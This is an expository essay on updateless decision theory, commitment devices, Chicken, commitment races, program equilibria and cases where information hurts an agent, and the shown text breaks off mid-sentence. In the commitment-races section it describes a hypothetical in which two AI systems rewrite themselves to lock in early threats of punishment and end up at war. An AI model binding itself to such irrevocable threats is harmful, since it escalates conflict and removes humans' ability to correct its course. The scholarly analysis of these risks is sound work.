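Soto also described the choice formally. Let S be the set of all pieces of information that an agent could respond to in future. The agent updates on a piece of information p if at least one of its decisions would have been different had p been different. An updateless commitment is a subset of S whose members the agent binds itself not to update on.

An agent that commits to ignoring nothing in S is completely updateful, and one that commits to ignoring all of S is completely updateless. If S has three members, p, q and r, there are eight possible commitments. An agent that ignores only p is more updateful than one that ignores both p and q. But being updateless isn't simply a matter of degree, because we can't rank an agent that ignores only p against one that ignores only q. Each can respond to something that the other ignores.

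A "completely updateless" agent here ignores everything in S, so it does the same thing whatever it learns. This is stricter than the ordinary sense of "updateless", in which an agent can respond to a piece of information if its prior favours doing so. In Soto's terms, the ordinary updateless agent uses its prior to pick one of the subsets.

In practice S is infinite, and most of its subsets are too complicated for any program to describe. The agent therefore has to commit to a program that accepts or rejects each piece of information as it arrives. A simple program might reject every statement that contains a certain word. A more complex one might run a copy of the agent's own reasoning on each statement, but the agent would find it harder to predict what it will accept. The copy could also respond to a harmful fact while deciding whether to pass it on, which leads back to the regress.

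The agent doesn't know all of S either. There are statements it has never considered, including some it would immediately recognize as true or false if it did. It also gains new information by working out what a filtering program will accept. So at each step it must use the beliefs it has so far to decide whether to think further or to stop and commit.

One piece of information can also reveal another. An agent that commits to ignoring whether the digit is odd achieves nothing if it still responds to whether the digit is a 7. Soto considers rebuilding S out of independent pieces, but doubts that this is possible in realistic situations. He concludes that refining the formalism further would do little to help us decide which kind of updatelessness to adopt.

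### Responding to calculations but not to observations

One of Soto's readers proposed that an agent should be updateless about what it observes but updateful about what it computes. Such an agent would pay Parfit's driver, leave the $1,000 in the transparent boxes and pay after a coin toss. But it would refuse to pay once it had worked out that the digit was odd.

The reader drew the line there because the rule allows cooperation in the kinds of prediction problems common in the real world and never discourages an agent from thinking clearly. Bets on digits of pi seem rare, and an agent that expected one could use an ordinary commitment device, such as building another agent to take its place.

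We can compare the rule with the alternatives by asking what each agent would expect to receive, judged by someone who gives odd and even the same probability. The devices are on offer before the coin toss and for as long as the agent exists:

| | Coin toss | Digit the agent computes later | Digit the agent has always known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful, no device | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Updateful, with a device | $450 | $450 | $0 |
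| Updateless about observations only, no device | $450 | $0 | $0 |
| Updateless about both, no device | $450 | $450 | $450 |

The middle column shows that the rule can discourage thinking after all. If the agent doesn't compute the digit, it treats the predictor's report that the digit is odd as an observation and pays, so its expected payoff is $450. If it computes the digit first, its expected payoff is zero. Without a device, it should therefore be willing to give up nearly $450 to avoid the calculation. It could even read the digit from a printed table and still pay, although it would know just as much as if it had calculated the digit.

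Soto first objects that there is no sharp line between computing and observing. He cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that we can cleanly separate truths that depend only on meaning from truths that depend on the world. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes a safe that opens once you have solved a mathematical problem. What is inside the safe is an ordinary fact about the world, but you can learn it by calculating.

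The reader who had proposed the rule answered that whatever comes in through the agent's senses is an observation, and whatever it works out internally is a computation. Someone else added that a mathematical question has only one possible answer, which unlimited computing power would reveal, whereas no amount of computing would reveal how a coin landed. These replies make the rule clear enough to follow, and Soto was unsure whether Quine's point would matter in practice. But the first reply implies that the agent should treat the printed table and its own calculation differently, and it doesn't explain why.

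Soto considered a second objection more serious. Even if everyone agreed on where to draw the line, some agents might not respect it. They could gain an advantage by refusing to respond to what they work out about others, which matters most in Chicken between two agents who can both commit. The reader asked for a realistic example in which being updateless about mathematics would help, because in the bargaining cases in Soto's essay it seemed to lead to terrible decisions. Soto worried that the advantage might look real to an agent whose early beliefs were poor, though he didn't claim that it would be real, and he doubted that all agents would come to forgo it. He still thought it very likely that nearly all deliberation is mostly safe.

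He also pointed out that an agent that relies on a device must use it before thinking very much, so it may commit to something foolish. The reader was prepared to lose some money in such cases, much as a follower of EDT might rely on an outside device in a world full of transparent boxes. Under the rule, as under CDT and EDT, an agent that has always known the digit should keep the $100. Anyone who thinks such an agent should pay still has to explain why it should act on beliefs it never held.

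## Chicken between two agents who can both commit

In most of the cases so far, only one side had a use for a commitment device. The driver in the desert, the predictor and the partner in the trust game just reacted to what they expected. When both sides can bind themselves, a commitment that would protect either one acting alone can be disastrous for both if they both make it.

The standard example is the game of Chicken. Alice and Bob drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Their payoffs, with Alice's first, are:

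| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Alice goes straight | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose Bob knows that Alice will look at what he does before she chooses. If he goes straight, she will swerve, because −1 is better than −10. He therefore goes straight, and she gets −1.

Alice could instead commit blind, by throwing her steering wheel out of the window before she knows anything about Bob. If he has done the same, they crash. If he hasn't, he sees that she can't swerve, so he does. Let p be the chance that Bob has also committed blind. Alice then expects

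p × (−10) + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 12p,

which is more than −1 as long as p is below 1/4.

So Alice may choose to give up free information that could save her life. She would do better still if she could look while Bob believed that she had committed blind. He would swerve if he still could, and she would swerve if he couldn't, which is worth 2 − 3p to her. If p is 0.1, her options compare as follows:

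| | Alice's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| She looks, and Bob knows it | −1 |
| She commits blind | 0.8 |
| She looks, and Bob thinks she has committed blind | 1.7 |

As in the trust game, secrecy would repair the loss. A visible commitment would repair it too, if Alice were the only one who could make one. But Bob faces the same choice, and what happens depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other has committed blind:

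| | Bob puts the chance at 0.1 | Bob puts the chance at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice puts the chance at 0.1 | Both commit and get −10 | Alice gets 2, Bob gets −1 |
| Alice puts the chance at 0.4 | Alice gets −1, Bob gets 2 | Neither commits |

In the top left corner, each expected 0.8 and acted correctly on that belief.

Each agent wrongly thought the other unlikely to commit, and that mistake may be to blame for the crash. But the power to commit makes them both worse off even if their beliefs are accurate. Suppose that when neither has committed, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 0.5 to each. (The figure of −1 for looking first was based on Bob going straight whenever Alice waits, and they can't both do that to each other.) They don't need a device to enforce the toss, because the loser would rather swerve than crash.

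Waiting is then worth 0.5 − 1.5p, and committing blind is better only if p is below 1/7. In the equilibrium where Alice and Bob behave alike, each commits with probability 1/7. They crash in one game out of 49, and each expects 2/7, or about 0.29. If neither could commit, they would toss the coin every time and each would expect 0.5.

### The race to commit first

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how such situations push agents to commit earlier and earlier. Kokotajlo considers agents who choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how they came to face their options. Such an agent will threaten anyone it thinks might give in and won't retaliate. It will also give in to credible threats itself, even if people make them only because it gives in. Whoever commits first can therefore control anyone who learns of the commitment later.

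Committing "first" here means committing before learning what the other agent will do, not committing earlier in time. An agent can learn this just by thinking. In his essay on updatelessness, Soto imagines a player who starts to wonder how aggressive her opponent will be. She realises that if she goes on thinking, she may discover something that makes her back down, so she quickly commits to being aggressive. Like the agent that had a reason not to compute the digit of pi, she is avoiding the results of her own reasoning.

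All the agents would benefit if everyone learned and thought more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and a pot grows until one of them takes it. Each player wants to take the pot just before the other does. As a result, agents may make commitments they would have rejected after a little more thought.

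In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are mathematical rules for dividing a gain, and they don't always give the same split. Years later the systems meet and end up at war. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could make such commitments more easily than people, because they can alter their own code and can more easily convince others that they have done so. But he isn't sure the problem is big. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

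In the discussion of *The Commitment Races problem*, a commenter pointed out that an agent can refuse to look at the other's commitment. If Bob drives blindfolded, Alice gains nothing by throwing out her steering wheel. One reply was that putting on a blindfold is much like making a commitment, because Bob hopes Alice will see it and adapt.

If both wear blindfolds, they are back in the original game with no way to coordinate. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each goes straight with probability 2/11, they crash about 3% of the time, and each expects −2/11. With public ignorance, Bob therefore gets more than the −1 he would get if Alice knew he would look and respond, but less than he would get from a coin toss.

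### Two updateless agents

An updateless agent acts as though it had chosen its policy before learning anything. Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that such an agent has an advantage over updateful opponents in this kind of race. It can adopt a policy of going straight whatever it sees, and an updateful opponent who recognizes this policy will swerve.

When two updateless agents meet, both want to be able to move first. Each would also like to know exactly how the other will respond to its policy, but it has to choose that policy without updating on what it finds out. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing a single act because there are more options to consider, yet an agent that wants others to take its policy into account has to choose quickly, and in a way that is simple enough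 to predict.

Demski compares this to coordinating by having everyone write a decision on a slip of paper without peeking. Updateful players must also guess what the others will do, but they can draw on past experience. Most accounts of how players settle on one equilibrium rely on this kind of learning, in real or imagined repetitions of the game.

An updateless agent can coordinate with its own possible selves because they all share its prior, but two different agents have no reason to expect their priors to match. According to Demski, people's beliefs are similar in practice because they have learned a great deal from living in the same world for a long time. An agent that judges policies by what it believed before that learning sets aside what would have brought its beliefs into line with other people's. Demski still thinks agents should be updateless about what they observe, but he doubts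 that they should be updateless about what they calculate, and he is uncomfortable with treating the two so differently.

### Whether information can harm an updateless agent

In a February 2024 essay, Soto treats Chicken as involving the same trade-off as the bet on pi. If Alice lets her choice depend on Bob's, she can always avoid a crash, but she gives him power over what she does. If her choice doesn't depend on his, she may scare him off or she may crash.

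Yudkowsky objected to the essay, arguing that updatelessness is what prevents information from harming an agent, unless someone punishes the agent just for learning it. He added that anyone who did so would end up worse off.

If Alice is updateless and her policy is to go straight whatever she sees, she can safely watch everything Bob does. If she would instead swerve on seeing Bob go straight, he goes straight because what she sees will change what she does, not to punish her for looking.

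The reader who had suggested that an agent can always fall back on what its ignorant self would have done also concluded that updateless agents shouldn't end up in commitment races. The reader's reason was that these races arise only if each agent fears what it might learn about the others' commitments.

Soto admitted that he had caricatured updateless agents by calling them scared of information. But such an agent still has to decide in advance, based on its prior, whether its actions will depend on what it learns, and agents with different priors may decide this in ways that clash. Soto compares this to agents that insist on different notions of fairness.

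The game shows how both sides can be right. If Alice does what her ignorant self would have done, she is guaranteed the payoff she would have got by committing blind. Under her prior, that payoff is worth 0.8 in expectation. If Bob has also committed blind, it is −10, and she gets it despite knowing that he has committed. The information leaves her no worse off than ignorance would have, but she had already decided not to use it. If she had been updateful and unable to bind herself, she would have swerved and got −1, so her loss comes from having commitment power.

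Soto told Yudkowsky that he shares the intuition that we should judge policies in advance, and that someone who only wants the highest expected utility by their prior should be updateless. But he suspects that updateless agents will do worse on average in complex environments, because they get stuck with poor early beliefs and fail to coordinate. He compares them to gamblers who go broke maximising their expected winnings while more cautious bettors survive. Updateful agents, though, may lose most of what they have to bullies, and Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

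Another commenter doubted that updateless agents can race at all, because an agent that calculates its decision only discovers what the decision was always going to be, so neither agent decides first. Soto replied that neither agent knows the result until it has finished reasoning. In the meantime, each may believe that if it chooses to be aggressive, the other is more likely to back down, perhaps because the other is simulating it. If an agent thought the other's choice was completely independent of its own, it would have no reason to race.

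Soto also understands Yudkowsky to expect that very capable AI systems will be intelligent enough to avoid commitment races. Soto answers that intelligence reliably helps with tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but not with beating a copy of yourself. As all the players become more capable, they get better at coordinating, but also at tricking one another out of a little more.

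### Making bullying unprofitable

Yudkowsky had proposed a remedy in the comments on Kokotajlo's post. He thinks commitment races occur only between agents who behave foolishly when someone seems committed. Suppose he is dividing $10 with someone who demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing unless he gets it. Yudkowsky thinks $5 would be fair, so he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so he gains nothing from the demand, however early he committed to it.

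In Chicken, the coin toss seems fair and is worth 0.5 to each player. Suppose Bob has committed to going straight, and Alice goes straight anyway with probability r. Bob's expected payoff is then 2 − 12r, which is less than 0.5 if r is above 1/8. If Bob knows before he commits that r is above 1/8, he will prefer to toss the coin.

But a Bob who commits anyway makes this policy costly. If Alice goes straight one time in eight, she expects

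7/8 × (−1) + 1/8 × (−10) = −2.125,

compared with −1 if she simply swerves. Let c be the share of opponents who commit whatever her policy is, and suppose the rest accept a coin toss if she resists and go straight if she doesn't. Resisting is then worth 0.5 − 2.625c, which is more than −1 as long as c is below 4/7.

Resistance works well if everyone practises it, because nobody then gains by committing blind. If few others resist, Alice may still prefer to commit blind, which is worth 2 − 12c to her against opponents who don't resist and is better than resisting if c is below 0.16. To resist, she must also be willing to carry out the policy when it hurts her. Once Bob has committed, any chance of a crash lowers her payoff, so an updateful Alice with no device would swerve.

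Refusing unfair demands only some of the time also limits the damage when people disagree about what is fair. Suppose two players each believe they deserve $6 of the $10. If one demands $6, the other thinks the demander deserves only $4 and agrees slightly less than two-thirds of the time. They lose the money about one time in three, whereas they would always lose it if they refused every demand they considered unfair.

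Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such cases well. But he pointed out that Yudkowsky's reasoning considers more than expected consequences, in the narrow sense Kokotajlo gives that term, while most experts' accounts of rationality, including CDT and EDT, do not. So he was not confident that the AI systems people build will reason as Yudkowsky does.

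Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and didn't know how to turn what Yudkowsky would do in one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

One difficulty is deciding which opponents to resist. Swerving is best against a madman who would go straight in any case, but an opponent who knows the agent swerves for madmen can make himself one. A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argued that an updateless agent can swerve for the first kind of madman and go straight against the second, so that no one has a reason to go mad in order to exploit it.

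The commenter then defined an agent that chooses the act for which it can prove the highest guaranteed utility. In Chicken, it swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. A critic said they would go straight against such an agent if it had far more computing power than a human, because it would work this out and swerve. The commenter accepted that someone who reasons this way beats the agent. Like Dai's smart players, the agent loses because of what it can find out. Another participant concluded that games with several players have no single best strategy, because the best strategy depends on the other players.

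### Revising the prior after the commitment

An agent that commits early may not have thought of everything that matters. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider what an updateless agent should do when a new possibility occurs to it. A closed-minded agent ignores the possibility and keeps to its policy. An open-minded agent works out what its prior should have been if it had thought of the possibility from the start, and then follows the best policy under that revised prior. It still doesn't update on what it has observed.

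Their example is a version of Chicken in which Bob moves first but predicts Alice perfectly. A normal Bob goes straight only if he predicts that she will swerve in response. Alice plans to go straight whatever he does, so she expects him to swerve. When he goes straight, she realizes that he might be crazy, meaning that he always goes straight.

Suppose she decides that she should have given this a probability of 0.3 from the beginning. By that prior, always going straight is worth 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 2 = −1.6. If her policy is to swerve when Bob goes straight, even a normal Bob will go straight, so she gets −1. This is better, so she swerves. The threshold is a probability of 1/4, the same as for committing blind. (Macé and colleagues get 1/10, because in their game Alice gets only 0 if she goes straight and Bob swerves.)

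If she bases her decision on 0.2 instead, always going straight is worth −0.4, so she carries on and crashes. A normal Bob would have swerved if he had predicted that she would go straight, so the Bob in front of her must be crazy. An updateful Alice and an open-minded Alice would both realise this, but only the updateful one would act on it.

Open-mindedness also lets a normal Bob exploit Alice. If he foresees that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers, he can go straight to make her think of them. She then gets −1, whereas she would have got 2 against a normal Bob if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues also define a version that refuses to revise its policy when doing so would let others exploit it, but this version crashes into a crazy Bob. They show that no version can both always follow the policy that is best under the revised prior and always avoid exploitation.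 They prefer the version that follows the best policy.

This remedy helps agents that overlooked something, but not two agents who each considered that the other might commit blind and gave it a probability of 0.1. Soto therefore thinks that open-mindedness leaves the trade-off in place and only helps identify which partial commitments are fairly safe. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a wiki entry that Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Deciding which changes to allow remains the difficulty.

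An open-minded agent may also want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest that others might find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. If so, agents could race to become closed-minded. One of Soto's readers answered that an open-minded agent can take this into account. If it knows a specific reason why others would punish it for staying open-minded, and gives that reason enough weight, it should become closed-minded by its own standard. Without such a reason, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness will hurt the agent.

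### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Alice and Bob crash because each commits without making an exception for the case where the other has also committed. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1956 that a bargainer who wants to make a threat has to commit to a conditional choice. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code.

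In Chicken, both players could submit a program with this rule: "If the other program is identical to this one, use a shared coin toss to decide who swerves. Otherwise, go straight." If both do, each gets 0.5 on average. A player who submits a different program faces an opponent who goes straight, and gets at most −1. So neither player has a reason to switch, and neither has to move first.

However, because the rule contains a threat, the two agents may crash if Bob's program has the same effect but one line is different. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria that rely on comparing code very brittle. They study programs that run each other instead, and so respond in the same way to any two programs that behave alike. These are more robust, but they can't reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless they share a source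 of randomness.

Even perfect conditional commitments don't help players with wrong beliefs about each other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants that have to agree on one of three meeting times. The first time gives 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses these payoffs, and the third gives 1 to each. If they don't agree, both get nothing. Each assistant submits a program, which can make its choice depend on the other's code in any way. Each thinks the other's program will probably demand its own favourite time but give way to one that never yields, so both submit programs that never yield, and they don't meet.

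The proposed remedy is renegotiation. Each program has a default strategy and checks what would happen if both sides followed their defaults. If the result would be bad for both, and both programs accept the same improvement, they carry it out instead. The assistants would then meet at the third time.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what players believe, this willingness is safe up to a point, though a player might worry that it weakens her threats. She can always safely accept an improvement that gives each side the lowest payoff that side gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

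In Chicken, that payoff is the −1 that a player gets by swerving while the other goes straight. Suppose Alice would agree to replace an otherwise certain crash with a lottery worth −1 to each of them. For example, they could crash with probability 1/7 and otherwise toss a coin to decide who swerves. When she has committed to going straight, Bob gets −1 whether he swerves or goes straight too, so her offer gives him no reason to go straight. If she offered a simple coin toss instead, going straight would be worth 0.5 to him, so he would never swerve and she would lose her chance of getting 2.

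With this kind of renegotiation, committing blind is worth 2 − 3p, which is never less than −1. So Alice and Bob would both still commit, but each would get −1 instead of −10. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this. Their results assume that the programs can read each other exactly and that nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate. An agent that committed before it thought of renegotiation may be unable to add it later.

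A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested a conditional commitment that would leave agents free to keep thinking. An agent could bind itself to agree with future bargaining partners on a shared model of the world, and then to divide the gains by some accepted rule, though the agents would still have to agree on the rule. Kokotajlo thought the idea might be reasonable, but wanted a stronger reason to think it safe, since other commitments that had seemed good to him turned out to be dangerous.

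### Disclosing information on conditions

Agents may also have secrets that they would share only if the other side could not misuse them. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war over territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and fighting reduces each country's payoff by 0.2. Country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong.

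A strong country 2 can expect 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from fighting, so it rejects any smaller share of the territory, while a weak one accepts 0.2. If country 1 offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when country 2 is weak and expects 0 from the war when country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.64. Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and a strong country 2 goes to war, though both countries would have preferred a peaceful division that gave country 2, say, 0.8.

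Country 2 could prove its strength by letting in inspectors. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack, so country 2 may keep them out and fight. Like the informed player in the trust game, country 1 suffers because the other side foresees how it would use its knowledge.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose commitment devices that set conditions on disclosing information as well as on acting. Country 2's device would admit the inspectors only if country 1's device committed country 1 to offering the agreed share and not exploiting the weak point. They prove that with such devices, an equilibrium can support any feasible agreement, including any efficient one, that gives each side at least what it could get if the others withheld their secrets and punished it. The power to commit can therefore remove losses that remain when agents can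 only disclose information.

If each program waited to see whether the other would disclose, neither might ever finish. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program, with a small probability, disclose and cooperate unconditionally, which lets a cheat exploit it slightly. An agent that shows its code may also give away the secrets stored in it. One solution they suggest is to let copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box, which deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything that the other side hasn't agreed to disclose.

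All of this requires more transparency than present human institutions or AI systems have, and transparency can also do harm. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovařík and colleagues on agents that can give up some payoff to simulate each other. Simulation can lead to cooperation if distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave agents worse off by making new threats possible. Distrust is the only obstacle in the trust game, but in Chicken the players also disagree about who should give way.

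The two countries have this disagreement as well. When country 2 is strong, both countries prefer any share between 0.6 and 1 to war. If country 1's device accepts only a share of 0.7 and country 2's accepts only a share of 0.9, each treats the other as a cheat, and they go to war even though both could have proved everything they knew.

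## Cases where the knowledge or the looking is itself the cost

With suitable commitments, the two countries could have shared what they knew and avoided a war. But someone who learns the ending of a crime novel before reading it loses the suspense, and no binding choice about what to do next will restore it.

### The spoiled novel

In a case that Schwarz adapts from Bradley and Steele, a reader chooses between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel for its suspense, but she can first look at a plot summary that names the villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to her if she doesn't know the ending and 3 if she does, and the biography is worth 6. Without the summary, she reads the novel and gets 10. With it, she switches to the biography and gets 6.

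If she had bound herself to read the novel whatever the summary said, she would get only 3. Secrecy can't help her, since nobody reacts to what she knows. An updateless reader who had seen the summary would also pick the biography, because even by her prior that is the best policy for someone who knows the ending. Any of these readers can decline the summary, but then she avoids the loss by staying ignorant. In Osborne's game, Player 2 could not get his old payoff by ignoring the news because Player 1 had already reacted to it, whereas the reader can't get hers because she can't read the book as if she didn't know the ending.

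Schwarz points out that her enjoyment doesn't depend on who the villain is. Before she sees the summary, she expects the novel to be equally gripping whether the butler or the doctor did it, so conditionalizing on "the butler did it" would leave her just as keen to read it. But from the summary she also learns that she now knows the butler did it, and that knowledge spoils the book. If we include this in what she learns, every possible result of looking implies that she knows the ending. Good's proof requires the results to cover every case, but these leave out the case where she doesn't know. Schwarz thinks the same is true of nearly all learning. This usually does no harm, presumably because few of our payoffs depend on what we know.

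Bradley and Steele deny that information is free when having it directly changes how much the outcomes are worth to you, as when a friend tells you how your novel ends or gives away the details of your surprise party. One of Schwarz's readers suggested treating a first reading in suspense and a reading with the ending known as different acts. On that view, a summary that reveals the ending is not free, because it takes away the option of reading in suspense.

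If we called information costly whenever it did harm, however, Good's theorem would be true by definition. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* instead treats gathering evidence as cost-free if neither the gathering nor what it reveals changes the utility of any outcome. The plot summary doesn't meet this condition, because it changes the value of reading the novel. A's information in the trust game does, because it changes how likely B is to enter but not how much A values any payoff. We can therefore exclude the novel without excluding the losses that made Good's theorem worth questioning.

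Even if we exclude the novel, the knowledge can still do harm. The statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld describe a taxi driver who threatens to reveal the ending of a play. Suppose his passengers are on their way to see it, and the evening is worth $30 more to them if they don't know the ending. His information is free, but they would pay up to $30 not to have it. If he knew that they never gave in to threats, he might not bother to make one, much like the blackmailer in Kennaway's thread. But such a commitment would help the passengers only if it kept them from learning the ending.

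### A predictor who pays less to people who look

In another of Schwarz's cases, Rain, what the agent learns is irrelevant. The agent may look out of the window to see whether it is raining, and then chooses between a black box and a white box. A reliable predictor has already forecast whether the agent will look. If she expected it to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected it not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one.

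A follower of CDT initially thinks the two forecasts are equally likely. Looking can't change a forecast the predictor has already made, so the agent uses the same probabilities to evaluate looking and not looking. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor expected it to look, and it will take the black box. Before looking, the agent values the black box at only 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so it prefers not to look. If it could bind itself to taking the white box, it would expect $1 even if it looked.

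A follower of EDT counts its decision to look as evidence about the forecast. If the predictor is always right, it gets $2 by not looking and $1 by looking. No commitment about boxes can make up the difference, because the white box is always empty for an agent that looks. The EDT follower's figures are also what agents actually receive:

| | Expected by CDT beforehand | Received if the predictor is always right |
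|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look, takes white | $1 | $2 |
| Looks, then takes black | $0.50 | $1 |
| Looks after binding itself to white | $1 | $0 |

The CDT agent estimates that the commitment repairs the loss completely, but every agent that binds itself to the white box and then looks will leave with nothing. Whether commitment would repair a loss can therefore depend on which decision theory we use to measure the loss.

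Yudkowsky made an exception for agents who are punished just for learning something, and according to EDT, Rain is such a case. An updateless agent that believes the forecast depends on its policy will not look either. If it has to look, and the predictor knows this, it can get at most $1. But if the predictor wrongly expected the agent not to look, and the agent knew she was mistaken, it could check the weather and still collect $2 from the white box.

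Unlike the plot summary, the view from the window passes Ye's test, since a dollar is worth the same to the agent whether or not it looks. But Rain is weak evidence that knowledge does harm, because the agent loses money only because the predictor pays less to agents that look. It would lose just as much if it looked out and immediately forgot the weather.

### A note that replaces a better guess

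Schwarz's Middle Knowledge also involves a black box and a white box. A psychologist has worked out which one the agent would take if it had no evidence favouring either, and she has put $1 in that box. Without her knowledge, someone else has seen where the dollar is and offers the agent a note naming the box. The agent is 90% confident that the note is correct.

If the agent doesn't read the note, it will take whichever box it is inclined to, and it can expect to find the dollar there. If it reads the note, it will follow the note and expect $0.90. So it should leave the note unread, even though the note is probably true and nobody would respond to the agent reading it.

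None of the usual policies solves the problem. Suppose the agent has no idea which box it would take. Under CDT, "black whatever the note says" is then worth $0.50, and so is "white whatever the note says". Following the note is worth $0.90, and doing the opposite is worth $0.10. All four are worth less than the $1 the agent expects from choosing without the note, because that $1 depends on the agent choosing in its usual way. Schwarz traces the failure to Good's assumption that choosing without information is worth the same as the best single act available, which needn't be true under CDT.

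The agent can still avoid the loss by picking a box before it reads the note. If it picks black in its usual way, the dollar is in the black box, and a note that says "white" must be wrong. The agent doesn't need to bind itself to its choice, because it has no reason to follow a note it already knows is wrong. The harm comes from reading the note before the agent has found out what it would have picked without it.

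### The unmarked clock

The knowledge in these examples was accurate or nearly so. In Ahmed and Salow's unmarked clock example, which they take from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, looking gives the agent evidence for something false.

The clock has no markings and one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. At a glance, the agent can tell the hand's position only to within one place on either side. If it points at 53, the agent learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the agent now gives "even" a probability of 2/3, although the position is odd. A glance misleads the agent in the same way at every position, because odd positions have even neighbours and vice versa.

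Two bets are on sale for 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the hand's position is odd, and the other pays $1 if it is even. Before the agent looks, each bet has an expected profit of 0.5 × $1 − $0.60 = −$0.10, so the agent buys neither. After a glance, the bet on the wrong answer seems to have an expected profit of 2/3 × $1 − $0.60, or about 7 cents. The agent buys it and loses 60 cents. The agent can work out before looking that this will happen wherever the hand is.

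To catch the mistake after looking, the agent would have to know exactly which positions its evidence leaves open. It knows that only a hand at 52 produces evidence that leaves open exactly 51, 52 and 53, and that the bet on "odd" then loses. So if it knew that its evidence left open exactly those three positions, it could work out that the hand is at 52. Ahmed and Salow find it implausible that a glance at an unmarked dial could reveal so much.

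They consider the objection that we can always tell what our evidence is, and that they have therefore misdescribed the agent's evidence. They admit that this is a natural thought, but it conflicts with the equally natural thought that a glance shows only roughly where the hand is. They don't try to settle the conflict. Good's theorem is supposed to be obvious, so for their purposes it is enough that it depends on a disputed claim about perception.

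Ahmed and Salow argue that an agent can act on evidence without knowing what that evidence is. Their example is a dog described by the ancient philosopher Chrysippus. The dog comes to three paths, smells that its quarry didn't take two of them, and sets off down the third. It acts rationally on its belief without knowing that it has one.

They also offer a variant in which the agent does know what it will prefer. The hand stays visible slightly longer at odd positions. The extra time is long enough for the agent to read the position exactly but too short for it to notice. Wherever the hand is, the agent ends up thinking "odd" is more likely and buys that bet. Before the agent looks, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × $0.40 − 0.5 × $0.60 = −$0.10, so the agent should still refuse to look.

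A more practical objection is that a glance normally makes the middle position seem the most likely. If the agent gave 80% to the true position and 10% to each neighbour, it would buy the winning bet. Ahmed and Salow accept this, but show that the agent still loses at a suitable price whenever it gives each neighbour more than 25%. For example, if it gives 40% to the true position and 30% to each neighbour, it gives the wrong answer 60%, and is certain to lose money when bets cost 55 cents. The agent would also have good reason to treat the three positions as equally likely if it had often guessed the position at a glance, and had been right one time in three and never out by more than one.

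Before the glance, the agent can avoid the loss by binding itself to buy neither bet, which gets it 0. It could even profit from the glance by using a device that detects which bet it favours afterwards and buys the other one, winning 40 cents every time.

The commitment also works if the agent is less predictable. In Ye's version, the clock has only four positions, and the agent correctly identifies its own evidence 80% of the time. If it buys the bet that seems best, it picks the loser 80% of the time and can expect 0.8 × (−$0.60) + 0.2 × $0.40 = −$0.40. With a policy of buying the opposite bet, it can expect 0.8 × $0.40 + 0.2 × (−$0.60) = $0.20.

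### What repairs a loss and what causes it

The agent at the clock lost 60 cents because glancing at the clock led it to make the wrong bet. It would have lost nothing if it had been able to commit, but it would be strange to say that the lack of a commitment device caused the loss.

Ye supports both points. Ye defends the general principle that if gathering evidence has no cost, an agent should always prefer a more informative source to a less informative one, provided it is certain to follow whichever available plan looked best before the evidence arrived. The principle covers blurred evidence like the glance, and it holds under most decision theories that permit Allais's preferences. The agent doesn't have to be sure that it will update its beliefs rationally, because a device that carries out the plan automatically is enough.

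The argument is that better evidence gives the agent more ways to match its acts to the world. Suppose one weather forecast is right 90% of the time and another 80%. Someone with the better forecast can follow it seven times in eight, at random, and do the opposite otherwise. She will then carry an umbrella on

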